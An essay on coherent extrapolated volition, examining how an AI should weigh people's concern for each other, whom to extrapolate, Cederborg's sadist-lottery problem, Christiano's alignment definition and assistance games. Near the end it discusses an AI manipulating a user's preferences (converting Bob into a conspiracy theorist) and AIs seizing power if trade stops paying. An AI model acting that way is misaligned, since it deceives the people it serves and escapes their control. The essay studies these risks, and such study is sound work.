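These objections are less serious for a proposal about what an AI should do than for a theory of what is good for people. The theory needs the right answer in every case, whereas an AI can leave a question undecided when the possible advisers disagree. But if Ann wants whatever Ben would want, she has no definite wish in those cases either.

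In general, owner-referring concern inherits the spread and muddle in the other person's volition. If half of the possible future Bens want the wood and half want the meadow, Ann's volition is just as divided, but her direct concern for oaks is unaffected. Suppose instead that Ben would prefer the meadow if he lived beside the wood, and the wood if he lived beside the meadow. Then Ann can't give him what he will prefer, because either choice makes him prefer the other. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the underlying problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it aren't stable.

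### When each extrapolation depends on the other

If Ann wants what the extrapolated Ben would want, the AI has to extrapolate Ben before it can finish extrapolating Ann. If Ben has the same kind of concern for Ann, the AI also has to extrapolate her before it can finish extrapolating him. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem when someone asked whether his moral philosophy was to want what everyone else wants. He replied, "Where would be the base-case recursion?", meaning that a chain of wanting has to start somewhere. He values other people getting what they want, but only as one value among many, and there are some things he wouldn't help people get even if their extrapolated volitions agreed on them.

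He also pointed out that you can't define "wiser" by asking what you would mean by it if you were wiser, because the question already requires a definition. But you can ask what you would mean by it if you knew more and thought faster, then ask that version of yourself the same question, and repeat until the answer stops changing. For Ann and Ben, one could start from what each wants now and update those wants in rounds.

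This doesn't always work. Suppose Ann and Ben have each come to want only what the other wants, and at the start Ann favours the wood and Ben favours the meadow.

| Round | Both update at once | Ann updates first | Ben updates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann: wood; Ben: meadow | Ann: wood; Ben: meadow | Ann: wood; Ben: meadow |
| 1 | Ann: meadow; Ben: wood | Both: meadow | Both: wood |
| 2 | Ann: wood; Ben: meadow | Both: meadow | Both: wood |

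If they update at the same time, they keep swapping preferences forever. If they take turns, they agree immediately, but the one who goes second gets their way. Yudkowsky would allow an AI to try another order of evaluation if the first gave no coherent answer. That wouldn't help here, because both orders give coherent but opposite answers. Whoever programmed the order would unintentionally choose between the wood and the meadow.

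The order stops mattering if Ann and Ben also have wants of their own and care about each other to a limited degree, with weights whose product is below 1, as in the equations for mutual concern. But if both wish they were more devoted, becoming the people they wish they were might raise that product to 1.

Growing up together offers another solution. The AI could model Ann and Ben talking the matter over, so that neither has to wait for the other's final answer. They would probably reach some conclusion, but it might depend on who spoke first or how tired they were. Yudkowsky would call this spread.

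Ann can avoid most of the difficulty if her concern refers to what Ben wants now, since the AI then only has to look up his present preference. Referring to his informed preference is less safe, because being informed may include knowing what Ann wants.

### Turning one kind of caring into another

Reflection might weaken Ann's special concern for Ben. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect you would spend the money differently after countless years of ethical reflection. You might no longer be able to justify giving your partner's interests more weight than anyone else's.

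If this happened to Ann, her owner-referring concern would become something like impersonal concern, and Ben might reasonably feel that he had lost a friend. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would follow a reflective self whose suggestions they strongly disliked. Ann might not want to become so impartial. If so, her wish to stay loyal should count when the AI works out who she wishes she were.

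Concern can also become more direct. Ann might study meadows to help Ben and end up fascinated by orchids. If he then changed his mind again, she wouldn't change hers. This resembles Smith's account of the voter who acquires a new desire along with her new judgement, but Ann's new desire would take time and some familiarity with orchids to develop.

Direct concern may not survive self-knowledge, however. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew that they came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice. Ann could likewise discover that her concern for the oaks came from a desire to impress Ben, and reject it. She might then be left with only a wish for his approval, which isn't a way of caring about what he wants.

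But people don't always mind having got a concern from someone else. Carlsmith notes that people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and few give up their affection when they realize this. Ann would lose her concern for the oaks only if she minded how she got it.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) reports Rosati's objection that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivational system, which her own ideals may oppose. Suppose Ann goes along with everything Ben wants and wishes she had opinions of her own. More information might only make her better at finding out what Ben wants. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of that system. Yudkowsky's third change similarly gives weight to Ann's wish to be more independent.

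But Carlsmith asks why a wish about one's wishes should take priority. Ann wants to be less devoted to Ben, but her devotion is also something she wants, and it isn't obvious which should prevail. Most readers are glad when extrapolation favors Fred's hope of becoming kinder over his hatred of Steve, but they may be less glad if it removes a gentle man's compassion because he wishes he were ruthless. Yudkowsky's proposal has the AI ask which of Fred's desires he wants included before it works out his volition, but this also gives priority to Fred's wishes about his wishes.

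Ann also can't rely on whether she would approve of the change afterwards. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If Ann read it, she might stop caring about Ben and the oaks and be glad she had seen through such things. Almost any process that changes someone's values thoroughly enough could win their approval this way. Asking for her approval beforehand would protect her from the novel, but it would also let her refuse arguments she ought to hear.

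### Whether people would agree

The AI is supposed to act only where extrapolated volitions agree, so it matters whether caring about other people brings those volitions closer together. Yudkowsky thought that love would help, because opposing hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

This is most convincing if both men wanted everybody to get what they want, or at least wanted everybody's life to go well. If each had adopted the aims of people he loved, the two could disagree as much as those people did. Owner-referring concern for a few friends doesn't produce general agreement either, because Ben's friends will support the meadow and Carla's will support the wood.

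In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic about agreement after reflection. They compare reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will put them far apart. People now agree about health and wealth, but this is weak evidence that they will agree in the future, because both are useful for almost any purpose. People may disagree much more once they have plenty of both and must decide what to use them for.

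Their main argument covers two possibilities. If there are objective moral facts, people may come to believe them, but the facts could be so strange that few would want to act on them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to reach exactly the same values. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best. Such open choices, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "free parameters", also include how much weight to give intuition against simplicity and how far to let reflection change one's present views.

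The walk illustrates well what could happen to direct concerns. If Ann reflects on oaks and Ben on meadows, neither has much reason to move towards the other's view. If Ann's concern is owner-referring, she supports whatever Ben comes to want, so they support the same outcome, although she may still see no value in meadows. If only Ann defers in this way, their agreement gives us no evidence about the meadow beyond Ben's own preference.

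Impersonal concern could give everyone the same general aim, which is why Yudkowsky's example of universal love is attractive. But the free parameters return when people try to act on that aim, because they have to compare the strengths of different people's preferences and decide whether to count the wishes of the dead, implanted preferences, or preferences that wouldn't survive reflection. Two people could sincerely want everyone's preferences satisfied and still disagree about the wood. Some people also have to want other things, or everyone ends up like Trammell's saints.

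MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly ask whether people will agree closely enough to reach a future that is nearly as good as possible. The AI may not need that much agreement. On Arbital's account, it could stop people from being turned into paperclips and leave them to disagree about pizza toppings. Almost anyone who cares about Ben, or about what he wants, would probably support protecting him from violence or disease. Choosing between the wood and the meadow is more like choosing pizza toppings.

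Carlsmith also accepts some disagreement between the possible versions of a person. He might reasonably defer to his idealized selves where most of them agree. For example, few of them are likely to devote their lives to eating bricks. Where they disagree, he thinks a person has to decide how much authority to give them and can't wait for them to tell her who she really is. For Ann, this could mean deciding now that when she tries to help Ben, what he actually says counts for more than what a wiser Ben would say. That decision would at least settle which Ben an AI should consult when it extrapolates the person she wishes she were.

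## Whether one caring person's volition would be enough

If Ann cares about what Ben wants, an AI that extrapolates her volition may have to find out what he wants anyway. It isn't obvious, then, why it should also count Ben's volition separately, or anybody else's. Extrapolating one kind person would be much simpler than extrapolating eight billion people, and her kindness might do the rest. Suppose Ann gets to decide whose volitions the AI will follow. She then faces a dilemma:

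1. Either Ann cares about what other people want, or she doesn't.
2. If she does, her own extrapolated volition will take their wants into account.
3. If she doesn't, she has no reason to have the AI extrapolate them.
4. Either way, she has no reason to extrapolate everyone when she could extrapolate only herself.

### What Ann's volition would carry over

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how Ann cares. Suppose Ben now wants the meadow, a chess club in the old station and an end to the town's fireworks, which frighten his dog.

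If Ann's concern is direct, her volition contains only the ends she has adopted from him. The AI would protect the oaks and ignore everything on his present list. If she had come to love chess through him, the AI would support the club, but only if she were still interested in chess after reflection.

If her concern is conditional, the AI would drop the wood. It would do nothing for the meadow until Ann came to value meadows, and nothing about the fireworks, which she has never thought about.

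Owner-referring concern carries over the whole list, including things Ann has never heard of, but Ben's wishes get only the weight she happens to give them. If she gives them half the weight of her own, and Ben dislikes the fireworks with a strength of 3 while Ann enjoys them with a strength of 2, his dislike counts as 1.5 and the fireworks continue. They would have stopped if Ann and Ben had counted equally.

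Strangers get less weight. Suppose everybody gives one friend half weight. Ben's friend Carla then has a weight of a quarter in Ann's volition, Carla's friend has an eighth, and someone ten friendships away from Ann has about a thousandth. Someone whom nobody in the chain cares about has no weight.

Impersonal concern comes closest to what premise 2 needs. If Ann gives her own preferences no special weight, the AI has to consult everyone to follow her. Even then, it would rely on her views about how to compare the strengths of people's preferences and whether to count those of the dead.

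In the extreme case, the one person contributes nothing of her own. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, compares the extrapolated volition of a median human with that of Claude 3 Opus, one of the company's language models. Its author, Evan, thought the choice was close but said he would probably pick Claude, largely because Claude seemed likely to defer to a reasonable extrapolation of what humans want. A commenter asked whether a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would be better still. Evan agreed that if such a rock had an extrapolated volition at all, it would be to ask him.

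Another comment on the post estimated that, with a generous enough extrapolation procedure, about 30 bits telling Claude to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition would be enough, and that GPT-2, a far weaker model, would need 31. A perfectly deferential Ann would be like the rock. Extrapolating her volition would be enough, but only because the AI would go straight to extrapolating the volitions of the people she defers to.

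### Including people one doesn't care about

Some reasons for including people don't depend on caring about what they want, and premise 3 leaves those reasons out. Ann might respect Carla's standing to have a say in her own future, might have made a promise, or might want to avoid a fight.

Arbital lists avoiding a fight as one of the main purposes of extrapolating everyone. If Ann asks Carla to support an AI that follows Ann's volition and not Ben's, Carla will want to know why Ann's is likely to be closer to her own. Nobody can tell before the AI has extrapolated anyone, so the obvious compromise is to extrapolate everyone. The article compares this to a dispute between two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's estimate or with one halfway between, but they could agree on an AI that works out the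 mass from the evidence.

A completely selfish person could accept this too. Suppose seven people have equal chances of winning a race to control the AI, and the race would destroy half of what there is to win. Each can expect a fourteenth of the total by racing and a seventh by agreeing to share equally. But whoever ends up with the AI no longer has a selfish reason to keep the agreement. Arbital suggests setting up commitments or checks and balances in advance, while nobody knows whose volition would win. Extrapolating everyone's volition doesn't provide these by itself.

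### How much caring the one person would need

Perhaps the one person wouldn't have to be especially kind. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that almost any human's extrapolated volition would probably lead to a good future. It says Putin has done terrible things, but attributes much of what dictators do to the demands of staying in power, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals. A ruler who could have anything he wanted wouldn't need to do these things, and he would still have friends and people he wished well.

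The post accepts that such a ruler might have his enemies tortured forever. It argues that this would outweigh the good in his future only if he also created vast numbers of new victims, which would take a much stranger mind. If he wanted crowds of admirers, the AI would design them to admire him, probably without the capacity to suffer. The post compares these admirers to the ideal cow for meat production, which would be a pile of muscle and fat cells.

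Commenters on the post were less optimistic. Some people enjoy terrorizing others, and admirers who couldn't suffer wouldn't satisfy them. A religious zealot might still want sinners in hell after he stopped believing in God, because hell had become part of his idea of a just world. A selfish ruler might not want to fill the universe with happy people, and could instead save its resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court at his mercy. The author replied that most people want children, and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe.

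If the optimists are right, it is because even slight goodwill can do a lot of good when there is so much to share. Someone with whole galaxies to give away could provide strangers with long and comfortable lives even if he gave them only a millionth of the weight he gave himself. But this works only for wants he can satisfy without giving up much of what he wants himself. If he wants a car park where the strangers want a wood, so small a weight is unlikely to save the wood.

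The post also compares his future with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, which is a low standard. Its author still favours broad representation, partly because it gives people less reason to race for control.

### Who belongs in the extrapolation base

If avoiding conflict is a reason to include people, it may matter who is able to cause any. Yudkowsky's proposal takes all living humans as its *extrapolation base*, the set of individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates. Someone who cares about animals may ask why they aren't in it. Arbital gives three replies:

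- Including mammals could build in a mistake. If their volitions ought to have a say, people would realize this after enough reflection, and the AI would then include them because people's extrapolated volitions favoured it.
- One can care about animals' welfare and still regret giving their volitions a vote. Extrapolated animals might choose to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.
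- People disagree about animals, and the programmers have no particular reason to side with those who care most. It is fairer, and less likely to start a fight, to give every person a share of influence that they can spend on protecting animals if they wish.

Arbital points out that the worries about mistakes and regrettable volitions also apply to most of humanity. The people who contributed to the AI could extrapolate only their own volitions. If everyone else ought to have a say, extrapolating the contributors' volitions would lead to that conclusion. If other people's volitions contained something horrible, the contributors could look after those people's welfare without following their wishes. The same reasoning would let a single contributor leave out all the others, which is premise 2 of the dilemma.

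The case for including everyone therefore rests on fairness and avoiding conflict. Animals and sapient beings elsewhere in the universe don't sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead or get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world. Arbital adds that many of the latter might have volitions as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose larvae eat other insects alive.

Excluding the dead is harder to justify. Their volitions would be less alien, and some of them contributed, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. But according to the article, the physicist Leo Szilard can't complain about being left out, and the living can include him later if enough of them want to.

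Arbital includes young children and members of uncontacted tribes, although they can't complain about being left out either. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and that these living people will be present in the future the AI shapes. Their relatives might also take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary.

Much of this is also true of Ben's dog. It is alive and powerless, it may be around for some of that future, and Ben would take offence on its behalf. It seems to be left out because "all living humans" is a simpler boundary and because of doubts about what an extrapolated dog would want. But similar doubts would also justify leaving out most humans.

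Even for humans, the Arbital article assumes that equal weight for every living person is a *Schelling point*, an option people would settle on without having to discuss it. A commenter on the article disputes this with five imaginary people. One wants equal weight for everyone alive, and another wants it for every creature the AI could plausibly extrapolate. A rich woman wants weight to reflect people's current influence, an old-fashioned man wants to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children wants to count future generations. The commenter doesn't find any of these options obvious enough to end the argument.

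The comment also questions whether equal weights would prevent conflict. Preventing conflict would require giving each person enough influence that they had no incentive to break the agreement, but equal weights would take a great deal of influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. This seems right, and it means that fairness can favour the uncontacted tribe while avoiding conflict favours the investor, although Arbital combines the two aims in one reply.

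The commenter thinks a superintelligent AI would create so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over shares, insofar as people only want happy, normal lives. But many people also want the world to be a certain way, and these wishes compete for resources. For example, the site can't be both an oak wood and an open meadow, however rich the town becomes.

### A selfish majority

Being fair to all living humans could mean being unfair to someone else, which Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90 per cent of people would want, even after any reasonable extrapolation, to have rights themselves but be able to create artificial people and hurt them. Suppose also that those who built, funded or permitted the AI are in the minority horrified by this.

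Normally, a minority that cared enough could hope to prevent this. Arbital's model is something like a parliament, in which each person's delegate has limited influence but can use much of it on one issue. A few committed vegans could then protect animals against a majority who hardly cared either way. In the imagined case, however, the majority want to be god-emperors so much that the minority cannot outweigh them.

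The minority also loses its reasons for sharing control. Sharing control would hardly be fair to the artificial people. The majority couldn't withdraw its support for the project, since in this example it never gave any. And the minority couldn't regard the majority's volition as wiser than its own.

The programmers could look at the result before the AI acts on it and stop the AI if they disapprove. But this would tempt them to overrule anything unfamiliar. According to the article, if ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they might have been horrified by a future without glorious deaths in battle. To limit the temptation, the programmers could show the result to one volunteer who can only answer yes or no. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off after a no, so that the programmers learn nothing but the answer.

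Arbital also describes a check in several stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone, disregarding any worries they would have about the check itself.
2. It extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by their contributions, and lets them accept or reject the result. They can't amend it, and they have to judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they could get something better.
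3. If they accept it, the AI acts on it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would neither extrapolate others' volitions nor care about their welfare.
4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely and people have to think again.

According to the article, there is poetic justice in the filter at stage 3, because someone who thinks it is fine to act unilaterally can hardly object when others unilaterally leave that part of him out. This is a good answer to people who defend unilateral action on principle, but it is less convincing against a hermit who only wants to tend his garden. With unchecked power, he might never think about anyone else, but he wouldn't hurt them either. The filter could still remove his wish for a garden, and he would then have to hope that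 somebody else cared about him.

### Which kinds of caring pass the filter

Ann's direct concern for oaks seems to fail. If she acted on it alone, with unchecked power, she would protect the wood without asking anyone, and a tree's survival isn't in itself anyone's welfare. Direct concern passes if the wish she adopted from Ben is about somebody's welfare, such as his wish that his sister not suffer. Conditional concern isn't much better. Ann would have to check whether Ben still wanted the wood protected, but consulting one man on one subject is hardly extrapolating other people's volitions.

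The filter requires some concern for other people, but not a willingness to share power with them. Impersonal concern is enough, so someone like Darwall's clerk, who wants people to do well but doesn't care about them, passes easily. A paternalist passes too, since caring about others' welfare is enough. So does an Ann who is kind to everybody but would have the AI extrapolate only her own volition.

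Owner-referring concern is the difficult case, because it isn't clear how many others Ann has to care about. If one is enough, most of the selfish majority would pass the filter, since they presumably love their children. If she has to care about everyone, the filter would remove much of what ordinary people want, including her special devotion to Ben.

Requiring people to care about all humans wouldn't solve the original problem either, because someone could be kind to every human and cruel to artificial people. Whoever designs the filter has to decide whether "others" includes artificial people. If it doesn't, artificial people depend on the contributors' second vote for protection.

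### People who want others to suffer

The parliament meant to protect minorities can also give some of them too much power, as Thomas Cederborg described in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). In the version he criticizes, delegates have to bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, although the AI never holds one. This stops a narrow majority from doing whatever it likes, but it also means that everyone has to account for the chance that the worst person wins.

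A comment on the post suggests a smaller version. Suppose four people want to share a cake, which is worth 1 to each of them, while a sadist wants to give them a severe spanking, which is worth −10 to each. If a lottery picked one of the five to decide, each of the four could expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so they would agree to a milder spanking worth −1 to each. The sadist would agree too if he preferred this to a one-in-five chance of giving the severe one. All five delegates would then vote for the milder spanking, although four of the five people wanted cake.

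Yudkowsky gave another example in a note added to the Arbital article in 2023. Suppose 1 per cent of people are trolls, and a troll can use the same resources to do 100 times as much harm as a friendly person can do good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The trolls could therefore demand that the AI use all resources their way in return for doing no harm.

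In Cederborg's example, a tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics would accept a lesser punishment, which could still be horrific, if it were much more likely than the maximum one. For each heretic, the AI might create 10^15 minds that the heretic cares about as much as possible and torment them for 10^15 subjective years. Most of the heretics' delegates would vote for this as long as the AI could think of something far worse. The punishment works through the heretics' concern for others, so it couldn't hurt someone incapable of caring about anybody.

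Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to start from a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to build such an AI.

Cederborg concludes more generally that whenever an AI does what a large group wants, each member has almost no influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, because billions of other people outweigh them. Cederborg suggests that the AI should ignore a preference about a person unless it is a concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI considering it. This would remove the fanatics' threat, since their wish to hurt heretics shows no concern for the heretics' well-being and the heretics wouldn't approve of the AI considering it.

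If the meadow gives Ben hay fever, Ann's wish for him to get it isn't concern for his well-being, so under the rule it would need his approval, which he would probably give. Her wish that he wear a cycle helmet is concern for his well-being, so it would count even if he objected. Her direct concern for the oaks isn't about him, so he would have no say over it, however much he minded the result.

The rule also applies only to people in the extrapolation base. It wouldn't protect the artificial people the selfish majority want to create, unless someone in the base cared about them.

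Cederborg's worry about control is even more serious if the AI follows Ann alone. In a group of billions, Ben would have very little influence over what other people want for him, but he would at least have a vote. If the AI extrapolates only Ann's volition, his wishes about how it treats him matter only as far as she wants them to.

### Being counted by right or by favour

An AI could count what Ben wants because he is in the extrapolation base, or because Ann is in it and cares about him. As long as Ann is devoted to him, he may not notice any difference. But reflection might make her impartial, or persuade her to care only about herself. If Ben counted only because she cared about him, he would then lose influence even though nothing about him had changed. If he is in the base himself, he keeps his own share even if he loses Ann's affection.

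*Moral alignment* (2025) raises this issue for animals. Its author had assumed that an AI serving human values would also look after animals, because humans care about them. After talking with Ronen Bar, who promotes moral alignment, the author worried that such an AI might ignore factory-farmed animals, shrimp and insects, because many people don't seem to care much about them. The post therefore proposes making AI directly good for all sentient beings.

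Under this proposal, animals' welfare would count by right, but their volitions wouldn't have to. A designer could accept it without giving wasps a vote, which avoids the worry about god-emperors. But people who care less about animals might still object that the designer was siding with one group. Under Arbital's approach, people who care about animals would use some of their own influence on the animals' behalf. The animals' protection would then depend on whether enough people care about them, and on what else those people want.

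One advantage of counting by favour is that the person doing the caring can refuse to pass on cruel wishes. If Ann cared about one of the fanatics, she could want him to have a good life but give no weight to his wish to hurt heretics. If he counts by right, that wish counts too, unless the designers add something like the filter or Cederborg's rule.

A right to be counted protects a person more than a favour does, even if the designers grant that right as a favour when they decide who is in the base. Similarly, a tenant with a lease is more secure than a guest, even if the lease was granted out of kindness, because the landlord can't throw him out just for no longer feeling kind. In Yudkowsky's proposal, though, people's extrapolated volitions can replace the original procedure. If they agreed on a procedure that left Ben out, he would lose his place in the base, although his own volition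 would have counted in the decision.

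## Giving a machine a goal that refers to what people want

How secure Ben is with an AI also depends on what its goal refers to. A programmer who wants a machine to serve Ben could tell it to protect the oak wood or to do whatever Ben wants. If Ben later came to care about the meadow instead, a machine told to protect the wood would keep protecting it, and might work against him.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined alignment by a goal that refers to what someone wants. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He meant this *de dicto*. If the AI buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, it is still trying to do what H wants, so Christiano counts it as aligned. An aligned AI would also try to follow H's wishes about when to ask questions. Before asking whether H prefers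 apples or oranges, it would consider how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

Christiano's definition is close to owner-referring concern, but it covers only what the operator wants the AI itself to do. Ben may want the wood to stand but not want a machine to bribe the council to save it. A machine that valued only the satisfaction of his wish about the wood might pay the bribe, but one that fits the definition wouldn't. It also wouldn't give Ben a pill to make him like the meadow, as long as he didn't want it to.

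It may be difficult to give a machine this goal by rewarding it for doing what people want. Christiano points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans aren't trying to achieve that. Similarly, a machine rewarded whenever it helps Ben protect the wood might end up trying to do what Ben wants, or it might come to value oaks.

### The dispute over the definition

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, objected that H might be wrong about his own values and want something harmful, and that an AI that did it would count as aligned. Dai also thought the definition left out urgent problems, such as helping people understand their values and protecting them from manipulation by other AIs. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could corrupt people's values. It might give people power faster than their moral judgement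 could develop, offer them entertainment they couldn't resist, or persuade them with wrong philosophical arguments.

Christiano replied that by "want" he meant an idealization that is hard to define, not whatever somebody currently says they want. He thought it useful to separate getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. But he accepted that a definition shouldn't be used to make some problems look less important, and he regretted describing the problems he left out as less urgent. Dai answered that most people would take "want" to mean a person's current understanding of what they want. Dai suggested adding adjectives, and was mostly satisfied with "*de dicto* value alignment" as a name for Christiano's goal.

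Dai and Christiano also disagreed about whether it matters if objective moral facts exist. Dai argued that if they do, someone could be wrong even about how he wants his values to develop, and an AI might have to warn him. Christiano asked for an example of an error that would be possible only if such facts existed, since people can be mistaken about their own preferences even if there are no such facts.

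Christiano's reply deals with the harmful wish, but only by reopening the question of whether Ben's present or idealized preferences count. He wrote in the original post that "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying" and that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem.

### Working for pay and sharing someone's values

An AI could also fit the definition without caring about its operator. Clippy, which wants only paperclips, could work for Ben and try to do what he wants because he pays it money that it can spend on paperclips.

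This can work even if Clippy doesn't share Ben's values, but Ben needs something to offer and some protection in case the deal stops being worthwhile for Clippy. Optimists expect that even very capable AIs would often gain more from working, owning property and obeying the law than from a risky attempt to seize power. Pessimists reply that AIs far more capable than humans might have no use for anything humans could sell them. The optimists' case seems to depend heavily on courts and police that the AIs couldn't easily take over.

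An AI that shared Ben's values wouldn't need wages. But "sharing his values" is ambiguous in the same way as "wanting what he wants", since the AI could value either the oaks themselves or Ben getting what he prefers. Either way, a small error in its values could matter a great deal if it is powerful enough to pursue them to the extreme, whereas an employer can often tolerate a worker with different values.

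### Words such as "my" and "we"

Giving an AI human values could also go wrong. Phil Goetz argued in *On my AI Fable* and a companion essay that many human values refer to the person who holds them. If an AI copies such a value, the reference may shift to the AI.

Suppose Ben believes that we should look after our own kind, and a machine copies this belief. It could interpret "our own kind" in three ways:

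- It could take the phrase to mean humans, because Ben is human. The machine would then look after humans.
- It could look for a description that explains why humans deserve care, such as being the most intelligent species on Earth. The machine would look after humans until AIs fitted the description better.
- It could keep the words as they are, so that "our" refers to whoever has the thought. The machine would then look after machines.

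Philosophers call the last reading *de se*, meaning "about oneself". Goetz thinks it is the most likely reading of human values, because evolution would lead creatures to favour their own kind. It would be a strange coincidence if people had considered every species and happened to pick their own. He also doubts that programmers could simply replace "we" with "humans". People's values are connected to their reasons for holding them, so the machine would be left with a concern for humans that nothing else in its thinking supported.

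A commenter on *On my AI Fable* replied that this isn't a problem for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system watches someone act and works out what he wants. If it sees a man reach for a cookie, it learns that the man wants a cookie. It doesn't start wanting cookies for itself unless somebody deliberately makes it do so.

Goetz answered that the system would also have to know why the man wants the cookie, how hungry he is and whether he cares about his health. He added that people often want an AI to act as a person would, not just to want things for that person. The commenter agreed that the vaguer plan of having an AI learn human values and then adopt them might have a problem.

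The reply seems right about a system that treats Ben's wants as facts about Ben. It can understand why he favours his own kind without favouring its own, just as a historian can understand a king's ambition without wanting to rule. Goetz's worry applies better to a system that imitates Ben's judgements, since it can copy his preference for "us" and apply it to its own kind.

### Assistance games

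In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley had already proposed a way to avoid simple copying. They note that a robot can learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee". The robot should always aim to do well by the human's standards, and should get better at this as it learns what those standards are.

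They described this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. With Ben as the human, it works like this:

1. Ben's preferences are represented by θ. Ben knows what θ is, but the machine knows only how likely the different possibilities are.
2. Ben and the machine both see the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Their actions produce a payoff that depends on θ. The machine's payoff is exactly the same as Ben's.
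4. Each sees what the other did, and the machine revises its estimate of θ.
5. The world changes as a result of their actions, and the next round begins.

Nobody has to tell the machine to learn what Ben wants, or tell Ben to teach it, because both do better if the machine knows. In an example from the paper, a paperclip is worth θ to Ben and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Ben first makes two items, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

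Suppose θ is 0.52, so Ben slightly prefers paperclips. If he ignored the machine, he would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the machine initially treated every value of θ as equally likely and assumed that Ben was ignoring it, it would infer that θ was between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth only 46.8 to him. If Ben instead made one of each, worth 1, a machine that interpreted this as a hint would make 50 of each, worth 50. Ben would lose 0.04 on the items he made himself but gain 3.2 on the items the machine made.

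The machine resembles someone with owner-referring concern. It makes paperclips for Ben but, unlike Clippy, would switch to staples as soon as it learned that he preferred them. It also has no wants of its own for Ben to take into account, so the two can't end up each waiting for the other to want something.

But the machine cares about Ben's payoff and need not care about Ben. In this respect it is like Darwall's clerk. Whether it respects his independence depends on whether θ gives his independence any value.

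The original game also assumes that θ never changes. If Ben comes to prefer the meadow to the wood, the machine can only treat this as new evidence about what he has wanted all along. After years of seeing him defend the oaks, it might treat his change of mind as a mistake.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether he has one. If some of Ben's friends have never settled whether they care about the wood or about him, there may be no θ to discover. The machine's questions might instead lead them to settle the matter.

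*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preference to change from round to round. The assistant sees what the human does and the resulting payoff, but can't tell what payoff a different action would have brought. The human's preference at the time determines the payoff, wherever that preference came from. This helps a machine keep up with Ben's changes of mind, but doesn't give it a reason to avoid causing them.

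### When the machine can influence preferences

A machine that can influence θ can raise its payoff by making Ben easier to please, much as Ann could have persuaded him to like whatever the council had approved. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model in which the machine's actions can change both the world and the person's *reward function*, which scores whatever happens.

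In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, its total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so when it plans for three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for cases with one possible, irreversible change in a person's preferences. If the average score after the change would be higher than the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

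Making the system plan less far ahead isn't a reliable solution. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes users' trust in a website only later, so in that case the short-sighted system is the one with an incentive to use it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences count:

| Rule | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The machine can gain by changing them. |
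| Final reward | Those he has at the end | His earlier objections to being changed don't count. |
| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | The machine may stop him from outgrowing them. |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the machine | The machine can't help him improve on them. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, provided the machine doesn't alter how they develop | The machine may be able to do very little. |
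| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking only one step ahead | Some kinds of influence pay off at once. |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it. |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | The machine may be able to do nothing. |

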